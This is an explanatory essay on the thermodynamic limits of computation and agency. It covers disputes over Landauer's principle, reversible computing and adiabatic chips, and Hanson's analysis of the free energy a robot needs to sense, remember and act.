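The philosopher John Norton, who with John Earman had attacked the use of erasure against Maxwell's demon, thinks no one has soundly proved Landauer's principle. *A Hot Mess* (Norton 2019) argues that Boltzmann's formula counts the states a system actually moves among. A memory must stay at 0 or 1 to be useful, so the fifty-fifty probability describes our ignorance of which one it holds. On this view, erasing the memory moves a particle from one place to another without reducing the number of states it can occupy. Norton thinks the entropy comes from lowering the barrier between 0 and 1, a step in the usual procedure that other methods might avoid.

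The physicists Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, reply that moving the particle directly takes one operation if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. Some other part of the machine must then hold the bit's value, so the information has only been moved. In their example, which uses a memory with N wells instead of two, lowering all the barriers raises the particle's entropy by k ln N, and slowly pushing the particle back into one well takes kT ln N of work. Norton answers that they have shown how one kind of eraser works and are only guessing that every other kind must work the same way.

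He is right that this example isn't a general proof. But an eraser that treats 0s and 1s differently is still a single physical system, so under the laws of motion the bit's old value must leave a trace somewhere, as with Maxwell's demon. That trace becomes heat if it ends up in a bath where nobody can track it.

Norton's other objection would raise the minimum energy a computation needs. Boltzmann's formula ties entropy to probability, so a molecular process that creates no entropy is as likely to be at its start as at its end. Making the end twenty times as likely as the start requires k ln 20 of new entropy, or about 3k, which is over four times Landauer's k ln 2. Odds of a billion to one require about 21k. The machine would have to create this entropy at every step, whether or not the step erases anything.

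Jordan and Manikandan think outside work can drive the process to completion, making the limit reachable. Norton replies that whatever supplies this work, including electric fields and the circuits that produce them, is also subject to thermal noise and has to overcome it.

The experiments cannot settle this. Jun and colleagues erased bits reliably using about 0.7 kT per bit, but they deliberately left out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the light source, and this equipment could easily have produced Norton's extra entropy. A better reason for doubt is that the extra entropy applies to each step, and one step can reset many bits. The magnetic field in Hong and colleagues' experiment acted on at least ten thousand magnets at once, so an extra 3k of entropy would be negligible per bit.

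If Norton is right about the noise, his result is better support than Landauer's for the claim that every goal uses up free energy, because completing any molecular step would create entropy, even in a computation that erases nothing.

### From one bit to a whole computation

Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". In its general form, the bound requires the heat entering each bath, divided by that bath's temperature, to add up to at least the entropy the computer loses. But a computer that takes in fresh random data as fast as it discards the old has the same entropy after each cycle, so the bound is zero. Nearly all the heat that real computers release comes from creating new entropy, and the theory is meant to explain why they create so much.

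One reason is that a machine wastes the least energy on the data it was built for. Suppose 90 per cent of the bits that a program discards are 0s. Each bit then has an entropy of 0.33k, and an eraser needs to release only 0.33 kT of heat per bit. The designer achieves this by making the left well deeper before lowering the barrier, so that a free particle would spend 90 per cent of its time there. Lowering the barrier then doesn't change the particle's probability of being in each well. If the same eraser receives bits that are half 0s and half 1s, it releases 1.20 kT per bit, whereas an eraser built for those bits could release as little as 0.69 kT.

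Wolpert and colleagues call the extra 0.51 kT a mismatch cost. For any computation,

mismatch cost = kT × [D(p, q) at the start − D(p, q) at the end].

p is the actual probability distribution over the machine's states, and q is the distribution for which the machine wastes the least free energy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all states, which is zero when the two distributions match. If an eraser designed for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is used on a known bit, the mismatch cost is kT ln 2, the same amount of free energy that the person who ignored the note wasted.

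Clocked digital hardware repeats the same physical process at every tick, but the statistics of its data change between ticks. The process cannot match all of these statistics, so some waste is inevitable. Precision also requires waste. Wolpert and colleagues review a theorem showing that a process in a steady state must create at least 20,000k of entropy if its output, such as the charge it moves, is to vary by only 1 per cent from run to run.

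*Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) calculates the minimum energy needed by a machine that runs the same computation repeatedly. If the machine is well matched to its data, this minimum depends only on the data and the function being computed. A machine with several users needs extra energy because it cannot match all of them. An animal also needs extra energy if its environment is unlike the one its species evolved in.

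By the same analysis, a robot's supply of free energy limits how fast it can compute. It can do no more computations per second than its power supply divided by the least work each one takes. Riedel applies a simpler version to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and so can erase at most about 10²² bits a second. For everything on Earth that runs on sunlight, the supply is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough to erase roughly 4 × 10³⁷ random bits a second at the temperature of the Earth's surface. These limits apply to computing that erases bits as it goes, and a machine can partly avoid such erasure.

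Mismatch also complicates the idea of free energy as a currency. Two robots with equal supplies can do different amounts of computing if only one was built for the data it meets. The other uses its energy inefficiently, but to do better it would need to know the statistics of its data in advance, and more energy is no substitute for that knowledge.

### How far chips are from the limit

Wolpert and colleagues report that ribosomes, which read genetic code to build proteins, operate within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit. Electronics is much further from the limit. In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in computing at about 1,000 kT, and Jordan and Manikandan gave a similar ratio for silicon in 2019. In 2026, Neuser and colleagues still described the best chips as orders of magnitude above the limit.

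A complete arithmetic operation uses far more energy than a single switch. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has a rated power of 1,000 watts and a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. That is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 150 million times kT ln 2 at room temperature and would be enough to erase 19 megabytes of random data at Landauer's limit. Part of the gap exists because each operation involves something like a thousand logic gates, as well as wires, clock signals and memory.

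## How far can reversible computing lower the cost?

Landauer's limit applies to ordinary computers because gates such as AND lose information. If both inputs of an AND gate are random, they carry two bits of entropy. The output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 bits, and in an ordinary chip the other 1.19 bits leave as heat.

The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli devised, keeps that information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. If it starts at 1, it becomes the opposite, called NAND, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. The eight possible inputs lead to eight different outputs, and a second Toffoli gate undoes the first.

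But every gate leaves extra bits behind. A computer made of Toffoli gates would gradually fill its memory with them, and erasing them at the end would release the heat the computer had avoided along the way.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear a computation's leftover data without erasing it. The machine records every step as it computes, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which turns the record back into blank memory.

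Suppose a machine checks whether three bits x, y and z are all 1. It has two scratch bits and an answer bit, all starting at 0. The table shows how the scratch and answer bits change when x, y and z are all 1.

| Step | First scratch bit | Second scratch bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put x AND y in the first scratch bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the first scratch bit AND z in the second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
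| Copy the second scratch bit to the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the second AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the first AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each AND is a Toffoli gate, and so is the copy, with one of its inputs fixed at 1. The scratch bits return to 0 whatever x, y and z are. This works because the inputs determine the scratch bits, so they were never random. (A circuit this small could write the second AND straight into the answer bit, but the copying step works for any program.)

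The machine has to keep its input, because an answer of 0 could have come from seven different inputs and discarding the input would lose information. If each answer can come from only one input, a second program that works back from the answer can clear the input as well. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, point out that this is impractical for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to invert. They add that a computer which runs the same program repeatedly will eventually overwrite its old inputs, which takes energy.

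The answer also takes up blank memory, which is a fuel. A yes-or-no answer takes up one blank bit, however long the computation. That bit can be recovered as long as someone keeps the input, because running the program again can turn the answer back into a blank.

A circuit can also discard information without wasting free energy, if its gates suit the statistics of their data. Condon and colleagues compared two circuits that find the AND of many random bits and then clear their inputs. A shallow tree of gates is fast, but the entropy it creates grows in proportion to the number of bits, while a long chain of gates is slow but keeps the entropy below a fixed amount. They also designed a circuit that sorts a list and creates no entropy, provided every ordering is equally likely. Friction would add to these amounts.

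### The price in time and memory

Bennett's first method only about doubles the number of steps, but its record gets longer with every step. A program that ran for a day would need enough memory to record the whole day's steps.

In 1989 he reduced the memory by saving only a few snapshots, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a copy of the machine's full state at the end of one segment of the computation. The machine can make or clear a checkpoint only while it holds the one before, because it needs the earlier state to recompute the later one. With four segments and room for three checkpoints, the machine makes checkpoints 1 and 2, clears 1, makes 3 and 4, clears 3, makes 1 again, and then clears 2 and 1. After these nine moves, only checkpoint 4 is left, and it contains the answer. With room for four checkpoints, seven moves would be enough.

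In this scheme each extra checkpoint doubles the length of computation the machine can handle and triples the number of moves. A more general version splits the work into k parts at each of h levels. According to Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, it covers kʰ segments in (2k − 1)ʰ moves, using h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For about a million segments, that gives the following choices:

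| Method | Checkpoints | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint | 1,000,000 | 2 million |
| Bennett's scheme, k = 10, h = 6 | 55 | 47 million |
| Bennett's scheme, k = 2, h = 20 | 21 | 3.5 billion |

The last row can be improved. With the fewest possible checkpoints, Bennett's scheme takes about n^1.585 moves for n segments. Yokoyama (2026), in *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains*, proved that the best schedule with the same number of checkpoints takes about n^1.332, and verified the proof in Lean. For the million segments in the table, this implies that any schedule with 21 checkpoints needs at least about 100 million moves.

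At the other extreme, Lange, McKenzie and Tapp proved in 2000 that a machine can be made reversible without extra memory, a result that *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (2024) calls classical. But their method can take exponentially longer than the original machine. Condon and colleagues list as an open question whether a reversible machine can always keep both its time and memory within a fixed multiple of the original's.

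### Letting the computer drift

Reversible logic removes the need to erase, but something still has to move the machine from its first step to its last. Toffoli and the physicist Edward Fredkin imagined a computer made of billiard balls. A ball at a given position stands for a 1, fixed mirrors act as wires, and collisions between balls act as gates. If the balls and mirrors were perfect, the computer would run at full speed without using up any free energy.

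Bennett explained why nobody can build a billiard-ball computer. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls, the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble their paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths every few collisions would use free energy.

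Bennett's alternative is a Brownian computer. Random thermal motion moves it from one logical state to the next and often back again, and a weak force makes forward steps slightly more common. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA, works similarly. In bacteria, it adds about 30 units a second and dissipates about 20 kT for each. According to Bennett, copying DNA, making RNA and building proteins dissipate 20 to 100 kT per step.

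The enzyme could use much less energy. If its raw materials were only 10 per cent more concentrated than at equilibrium, it would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipate about 0.1 kT per net step forward. But every attempted step risks a copying error, and a slower enzyme makes more attempts for each unit it adds. In Bennett's example, a system with a basic error rate of one in 10,000 makes about one error in 1,000 at 0.1 kT per step, and at 0.0001 kT its copy is almost entirely wrong.

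A Brownian computer also needs a way to stay in its final state once it gets there. Bennett's solution is a large drop in energy at the last step, which makes it unlikely that the computer will go backward. If the drive is 0.01 kT per step, keeping the computer in its final state 99.9 per cent of the time takes a drop of about 11.5 kT, whether the computation has a thousand steps or a trillion. This partly answers Norton's argument that thermal noise forces a machine to create several k of entropy to complete each step, because earlier steps can reverse and only the last one has to be secured. The computer still dissipates 0.01 kT at every step, or ten million kT over a billion steps.

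### The best speed

Running more slowly reduces friction but leaves more time for errors. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, point out in an appendix that these two effects together set a best speed. Friction is inversely proportional to the duration t of a step, so it uses a/t of free energy, where a depends on the machine. If errors happen at a constant rate, correcting those that occur during the step uses an amount proportional to t, or bt. The total for each step is

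a/t + bt.

The total, a/t + bt, is lowest when t = √(a/b), where its slope, −a/t² + b, is zero. At that duration, friction and correction each use √(ab), for a total of 2√(ab).

Suppose a step lasting ten microseconds loses 1 kT to friction, and the computer has a billion bits of memory, each of which flips by accident once a year. Identifying which bit flipped takes 30 bits of information, so correcting it might use about 20 kT. If the machine performs one step at a time, it uses the least energy per step when each step lasts 0.13 milliseconds. Each step then uses 0.16 kT, less than a quarter of Landauer's limit.

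Nearly all those errors happen in idle memory, so it helps to run more gates at once. With a thousand gates working in parallel, each step accounts for only a thousandth of the errors. The best duration for a step rises to 4 milliseconds, and the free energy used per step falls to 0.005 kT. A billion steps would then take a little over an hour. Leaving aside friction in the error checking itself, they would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly a twentieth of what Nvidia's B200 uses for a single arithmetic operation.

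The minimum of 2√(ab) is above zero for any machine that has friction and makes errors, but a and b depend on how the machine is built. Bennett notes that larger, heavier or colder parts make fewer errors, and he knew of no thermodynamic limit to the improvement. The speed that gives this minimum is best only if the owner is short of free energy. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that someone with plenty of energy and few computers would run them faster.

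Friction can make erasing worthwhile. Thumann and Soloveichik worked out the schedule that uses the least energy for a long computation when memory is limited and each step has a fixed duration. Suppose erasing a checkpoint uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move, and memory can hold four checkpoints. The best plan is to advance four segments with nine reversible moves, erase one old checkpoint, and repeat. Each cycle uses the energy of 17 reversible moves, or 4.25 per segment, compared with 9 per segment for erasing every old checkpoint. When steps are very fast, erasing can use less energy than a reversible move, and the best plan is then to erase every old checkpoint.

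### Reversible chips in 2026

Today's chips lose most of their energy by changing voltages abruptly. To represent a 1, a wire is charged by connecting it suddenly to the power supply, which turns ½CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Draining the wire to represent a 0 wastes the same amount. Adiabatic chips raise and lower the supply voltage gradually instead, so that most of the charge flows back and the chip can reuse its energy. Doubling the time each change takes halves the loss.

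*RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) presents software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. It gives the energy per cycle as the sum of three parts: friction, which shrinks as the ramp gets longer; leakage, which grows with time; and, in some designs, a fixed loss. Leakage has the same effect as errors in the formula above, so these chips also have a speed at which the energy per cycle is lowest.

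By Thornton's figures, switching one gate abruptly in a chip with 45-nanometre features uses about 720,000 times kT ln 2 of energy. Changing the voltage gradually, over a thousand times the circuit's natural response time, would still lose about 700 times kT ln 2. Landauer's limit is negligible on this scale, but logical reversibility still matters because if a gate discards information, its charge has no path back to the supply and the chip loses the full switching energy.

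Engineers have been testing this idea for decades. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell.

The best-known current effort is at Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021. Michael Frank, who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, now works there. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's first chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation in the company's August 2025 test. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip oscillating power supply.

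Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that, before the chip arrived, the company expected to recycle 50 per cent of the energy, based on simulations. The chip's logic consisted only of simple circuits such as adders, because the engineers had put most of their effort into the power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's own "energy-recovery factors" as 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors. If the factor is ordinary energy use divided by the chip's, 1.41 is a saving of 29 per cent, which fits the Science News figure.

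A 30 per cent saving would still leave the B200 far from the limits of physics, reducing its energy per operation from about 150 million times kT ln 2 to about 105 million times. In April 2026, Peddie still described Vaire's silicon as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

The power supply is a large part of the difficulty. An adiabatic chip needs several carefully timed voltage ramps, and nearly as much energy flows in and out of it as through an ordinary chip. A coil has to store that energy between cycles. If the coil lost a tenth of it each time, the chip could save at most 90 per cent, even if its logic dissipated nothing. DeBenedictis thinks coil losses were the main reason earlier projects stalled. He proposes superconducting coils, which would suit the small cryogenic chips that control quantum computers. For a chip like the B200, he estimates that the coils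 would need hundreds of layers.

Slowness is the other common objection. Thornton says adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one, and he doubts that anyone will use them for general-purpose processors. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a way around this for AI, whose calculations many processors can share. Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed do the same work with a tenth of the speed-dependent energy loss. But the owner has to buy ten chips, all of them leak current, and most designs need about twice as many transistors as ordinary logic.

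Very cold electronics can get much closer to the limit, but refrigeration takes away most of the advantage. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy for that temperature. Moving that heat to a room at 300 kelvin multiplies the energy by at least 75. The total is at least five times Landauer's limit at room temperature, and higher in practice because real refrigerators are well short of ideal.

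### When the goal is only an answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether a large number is prime. The number is already in memory, and there is no hurry. No known law sets a minimum free energy for each step of the calculation. The machine still needs free energy to overcome friction, correct errors and hold its final state, and it needs one blank bit for the answer.

In every machine that anyone knows how to build, these needs add up to more than zero, so the claim that achieving any goal uses up some free energy still holds. A perfect billiard-ball computer would refute it, but only in a world without noise. The claim is much weaker than it first appears, though, because better parts and slower operation can keep reducing the amount, with no known limit above zero. Free energy would then hardly constrain the goal, although the time, memory and hardware needed to save it might.

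A deadline makes free energy matter more. If a machine has to perform n steps one after another in a total time D, each step can last only D/n on average, and friction uses at least an²/D of free energy in total, where a is a constant. Halving the time doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of steps quadruples it. Adding a second machine reduces it only if the work can be split between the two.

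Few goals consist only of computing an answer from data already in memory. An agent that keeps running in a changing world takes in new data that it cannot recompute, so it eventually has to erase some.

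## What must an agent pay to see, remember and act?

A computer that only answers questions can undo its working and stop, but a robot has to observe its surroundings, change them, exchange messages and keep running. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) examined how much negentropy such a robot would still have to use up if its computer were reversible. He thought that an agent could do almost anything physically possible with negentropy and very little without it. He measured the robot's use in bits of entropy and traced it to the robot's goals, measurements, finite memory and messages.

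### A robot in a maze

Hanson's robot operates in a maze on a square grid. Grooves in the floor let it move and turn reversibly, and its four rods each record one bit indicating whether there is a wall.

Suppose the robot is looking for food, which for the robot means blank tape to write unwanted bits on. If it is certain to find some, the search need not use up any negentropy. The robot records every wall it touches, eats, and then retraces its steps to the start, using each wall to clear the matching record. It then knows that it has eaten but not where. If it wants to remember where, so that it can look somewhere else next time, it has to use up some blank memory.

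A robot that wants to leave the maze can find the exit, go back to clear its records, keep only a list of turns, and walk out. If the route has 20 left-or-right junctions, the list takes 20 bits. Once outside, the robot would have to go back in to clear the list by checking it against the maze. If it stays out, it must therefore store or erase at least part of the list.

The robot must use up free energy for whatever its final state has to contain, but it can in principle undo everything else. Knowledge that it wants for its own sake therefore takes up memory permanently, while knowledge that it needs only along the way may use up no free energy.

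### When the walls move

An agent can undo a measurement only if the thing it measured has stayed the same. If a wall has moved since the robot touched it, the robot can't use the wall to clear its record and has to erase the record instead. The better it can guess the wall's old position from what it sees now, the less free energy the erasure takes. If each wall has a one-in-ten chance of having moved, erasing an old record takes about 0.47 bits' worth of free energy instead of a full bit's worth.

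A robot that knew the whole maze and the exact law by which its walls moved could predict every change and waste no negentropy. Hanson notes that in practice, small uncertainties quickly grow until the prediction is useless. The robot could also think faster, so that the maze changes less before it clears its records, but it would then waste more through friction.

He advises turning bulky, short-lived data into a few lasting features and clearing the data immediately. When the robot reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and leave a one-bit "dead end" tag at the entrance to the passage. If every passage from a junction has a tag, one tag further back can replace them all. Individual walls may move often without changing which passages are dead ends.

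Later theory supports him. *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty* (2023) analyses engines that can observe only part of their surroundings and concludes that they should not keep information they cannot use. Under some conditions no strategy yields any net work, so the best policy is to store no information and take no action.

### Running for ever, and talking

A robot that runs forever with finite memory cannot reverse all its computing. Hanson adapts Bennett's checkpoint method, with k parts at each of n levels (k is a whole number, not Boltzmann's constant). Half of the robot's 2n processors compute forwards while the other half undo earlier work. After each full round of kⁿ cycles, which Hanson calls a grand period, the robot compresses and then erases one register, a block of memory that holds the machine's state.

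Messages can require less free energy than measurements because another robot can help to undo them. If the sender still has a record of what it sent, the receiver can send the message back, for instance on a physical tape, and clear its own memory. Both robots can store their messages during a grand period and return them towards the end.

This fails if a message takes longer than a grand period to arrive. If a grand period lasts 100,000 cycles, at a billion cycles a second, light travels only 30 kilometres in that time. Robots further apart than that would have to spend free energy on every message.

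Hanson uses a rough formula to compare how much negentropy these processes use. In it, each register holds S bits, friction wastes a fraction e of a register per processor per cycle, and the robot compresses a register to a fraction q of its size before erasing it. The robot also records fS bits of features per cycle, and a fraction c of them change within a grand period. The last column below gives an example with a million-bit register, k = 10, n = 5, e = 5 × 10⁻⁷, q = ½, and 100 bits recorded per cycle, a tenth of which go out of date.

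| Source of waste | Bits wasted per cycle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 2neS | 5 |
| Finite memory | qS/kⁿ | 5 |
| Features that change | cfS | 10 |

Measuring one ten-thousandth of a register per cycle wastes as much as friction and finite memory together. For measurement to waste less than either one, f has to be below 2ne/c, which here means 50 bits per cycle. A robot that recorded 10,000 bits per cycle would waste 1,000 bits, and storing the features until it could clear them would take far more memory than computing does.

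Hanson suspects that measurement will use the most negentropy for any agent with familiar kinds of interest in the world around it. The formula gives good reason to expect this. The robot can reduce friction by running more slowly, and can erase less often if it has more memory and longer grand periods, but both changes give the world more time to change before the robot clears its records. However, Hanson calls the model crude, and the values of f and c are guesses about what a robot would need to know.

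He also expected these thermodynamic requirements to matter soon. Extrapolating from decades of progress, he predicted that chips would lose less than one bit of entropy per logic operation by 2015, but in 2026 they still lose far more.

### A bridge, a proof and a fire

Hanson's first example of a goal that requires negentropy is a bridge. The robot has to give up negentropy for the bridge itself, but not necessarily for the scaffold, which it can take down afterwards. The free energy an agent uses can be stored in the result, dissipated along the way, or recovered afterwards. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) similarly separate the heat an agent releases from the energy it stores and the work it delivers elsewhere.

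Most of the free energy in a steel bridge is chemical. Splitting haematite, a common iron ore, into iron and oxygen at room temperature takes at least 6.6 million joules per kilogram of iron. The iron keeps that free energy until it rusts.

Real steelmaking takes much more energy. According to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, the industry used 20.95 million joules per kilogram of steel in 2024, down from about 50 million in the 1960s. This average includes steel made from scrap, which doesn't need its iron split from oxygen, so less than a third of the energy goes into new chemical free energy. Most of the rest dissipates. Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000) likewise found in *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* that steel plants used significantly more energy than the theoretical minimum.

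Storing the design of the bridge takes very little free energy by comparison. A design of 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, uses up blank memory that holds 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules of free energy at 300 kelvin. A cube of iron less than half a micrometre across holds the same amount.

Hanson describes the robot as using negentropy to make up the difference in entropy between the bridge and its raw materials. For steel this is misleading, because the iron and oxygen that come from the ore have more entropy together than the ore did. Splitting the ore takes energy, and supplying that energy uses negentropy somewhere else, such as in a coal seam. This is the largest use of negentropy in building the bridge, and counting only the bridge's entropy would miss it.

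If steelmaking were slow and nearly perfectly efficient, the bridge would still need 6.6 million joules of free energy per kilogram, but almost none of it would be used up. The owner could get it back by letting the iron oxidize in a battery, though this would destroy the bridge. While the bridge stands, its owner cannot use that free energy for anything else, so the strict claim that goals use up free energy captures only part of what a bridge requires.

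Raising ten tonnes of scaffolding by 20 metres takes 2 million joules. A hoist with a generator could recover most of that energy when the scaffolding comes down, so little of it is used up, but the builder still needs all of it to put the scaffolding up.

Nearly all the free energy that a printed proof uses is in its paper. A hundred sheets weigh half a kilogram and would release about 8 million joules if burned, whereas the text, at 1.6 million bits, fills blank memory that could have supplied 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of work. Even that small amount is recoverable. Hanson's robot uses free energy to store results that depend on evidence about the world, but a proof doesn't depend on such evidence. Anyone who could recompute the text could turn a digital copy back into blank memory, as with the tape holding the digits of pi.

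Some goals need no work from the agent. A kilogram of ice at 0 °C melts by itself in a room at 20 °C, so an agent that wants it melted only has to wait. Melting it this way still uses up about 24,000 joules of free energy, because an ideal engine running between the warm room and the ice could have delivered that much work. An agent with such an engine could melt the ice and still get most of that work. If the surroundings were at −10 °C, melting the same ice would take at least 12,000 joules of work.

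Burning a forest is a more extreme case. A match supplies about a thousand joules, and a hectare with 200 tonnes of dry wood then releases about 3.6 × 10¹² joules. An agent that instead burned the wood in a power station could turn perhaps a third of that energy into electricity.

These goals still fit the claim that achieving any goal uses up some free energy, since every real fire or engine dissipates some. But the target supplies the free energy, and the agent can finish with more than it started with. So even if every goal uses up free energy, it doesn't follow that every agent has to acquire a supply first.

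### Wanting only to know

Bennett's point that copying onto blank memory need not use up free energy also applies to an agent that wants to know something but has no plans to act on it. Takahashi and Hayashi include a proof of this to warn that a full accounting must also cover preparing the blank memory.

As long as the fact stays the same, the agent can use it to clear the copy and get the blank memory back. If the fact changes unpredictably, the agent can no longer do this, and the negentropy is lost. Knowing a fixed fact can therefore use up almost no negentropy, while keeping up with a changing one, as with Hanson's moving walls, uses up some at every change.

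The work an agent must do also depends on how it records what it learns. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025) calculates the least work needed to measure something and later erase the record, and finds that this minimum depends on the entropy of what the agent stores, not on how much it learns. A thermometer reading might take up 20 bits when the agent only needs to know whether a pipe has frozen. If the agent can reduce the reading to one bit before storing it, erasing the record takes at most a twentieth as much work.

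### Heat that an agent cannot avoid

Hanson presented his survey as preliminary and hoped others would check it. In *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025) have since proved a result close to his claim about the resources that measurement uses, for an agent that has to respond to each input before it sees the next.

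In their example, Bob keeps asking Alice, at random, either whether she is hungry or whether she likes sheep. If he repeats a question straight away, she must give the same answer, and otherwise she must answer at random. Alice therefore has to remember the last question and her answer, which takes two bits. Half the time Bob switches questions and her old answer is useless, so on average the two bits hold only half a bit of information about the next exchange. Thompson and colleagues prove that because of the other one and a half bits, an ordinary machine in Alice's role must give off at least 1.5 kT ln 2 of heat per question, however slowly and carefully it runs.

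The reason resembles Hanson's account of messages. A record of the last exchange still exists outside Alice's memory, and she could use it to clear her own copy, but by then she has to deal with the next question. An agent that could collect a long run of questions before answering any would avoid the extra heat. In this example, a quantum memory reduces the extra heat to 0.5 kT ln 2 because the memory can store the four possibilities in overlapping states.

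An agent must use at least some free energy to interact with its surroundings, even with perfect hardware, because it has to respond in time. This minimum is stronger support for the claim that goals use up free energy than anything known about pure calculation.

Measuring more often can make an agent less efficient. *An Informational Route to Negative Mobility* (2026) studies a controller that records which side of a line a particle is on and then resets its memory. As the interval between measurements shrinks, the information in each record stays finite, but the number of records per second grows without limit. The minimum power needed to process them therefore also grows without limit, while the useful mechanical output stays finite. This result applies to a controller that resets each record without using earlier ones. A controller that used the previous record to help clear the next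 would need less power.

An agent that passively reads a tape should predict as well as it can, because any pattern it can predict is a source of work. But when an agent's actions affect what it observes next, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) found in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* that maximally predictive agents are generally inefficient at extracting work. The most efficient agents have to forget some information that would help them predict. This result concerns only agents whose goal is to extract work, so an agent with another goal might still have good reason to remember more.

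### Looking before acting

Some actions work without any observation. A handbrake stops a car whatever its speed, and the lost information about the speed ends up in the heat of the brakes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved how much observation can add. If an agent wants to reduce a system's entropy,

reduction with observation ≤ best reduction without it + I,

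where I is the information, in bits, that the agent gathers about the system.

A simple example is a random bit that an agent can either flip or leave alone. Without looking, the agent cannot make the bit less random. If it looks first, it can flip a 1 and leave a 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. In a chaotic system where every error doubles at each step, an agent that can only nudge the system needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep it in place.

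That information requires energy. *Energetic cost of feedback control* (2022) models the controller as a physical machine attached to the system, and finds that the extra work it needs is at least as large as the entropy reduction it achieves, when both are expressed in the same units. This agrees with Sagawa and Ueda's limit on measuring and erasing.

In *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026) separately calculated the energy needed for moving, steering and sensing. Their model is a microscopic swimmer that travels at constant speed. An internal sensor points roughly in the direction the swimmer should go, and the swimmer keeps turning to match it while random motion knocks both off course.

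Moving dissipates a fixed amount of free energy, wherever the swimmer is going. When the sensor responds quickly, the entropy produced by sensing equals the flow of information into the sensor. Sensing still dissipates free energy when the steering is too weak to use the information.

If the swimmer has to stay near a target, greater accuracy requires more dissipation. When steering is weak, the minimum dissipation beyond that of propulsion is inversely proportional to the swimmer's typical distance from the target. At the most efficient settings, sensing and steering account for comparable shares of this extra dissipation, but with a needlessly precise sensor, sensing can dissipate much more than steering.

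Hanson expected measurement to dominate energy use, partly because the grooves in his maze let movement happen without using energy. But Cocconi and colleagues note that at larger scales, movement and other physical action usually use the most energy. Lifting a one-kilogram brick by a metre takes about 10 joules. At Landauer's limit, the same energy could erase a billion bits of camera data every second for more than 100,000 years. Measurement may account for the largest share of the energy a robot must use to think, but that energy would be negligible compared with what it uses to build anything.

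Energy cannot always make up for poor information. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derives a limit on how well any controller can perform a task with a given sensor, however much computing it does. The "free energy" in the proof is a statistical quantity, not physical energy, though better sensors may take physical energy to build and run.

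### Intelligence per joule

Several recent proposals rate agents by what they achieve per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest two ratings, one for learning and one for control. The first counts the bits of structure an agent learns about its environment per joule. They show that an agent that reuses its memory and returns to the same entropy after each round can learn at most one bit for every kT ln 2 of heat it releases, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 kelvin. The result combines existing theorems and depends on their assumptions about how the learner interacts with its data. For control, they offer a similar figure as a benchmark without proving it.

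They also give an example with two language models trained on the same text. The larger model needed an extra 4.4 billion joules to train, by their estimate, and could compress a billion units of test text by about 450 million bits more, or 0.1 bits per extra joule. But the score is proportional to the length of the test, so a test ten times as long would have given one bit per joule. The score also measures compression rather than knowledge of the environment's underlying structure, so the gap between 0.1 and 3.5 × 10²⁰ is weak evidence of how much better a learner could be.

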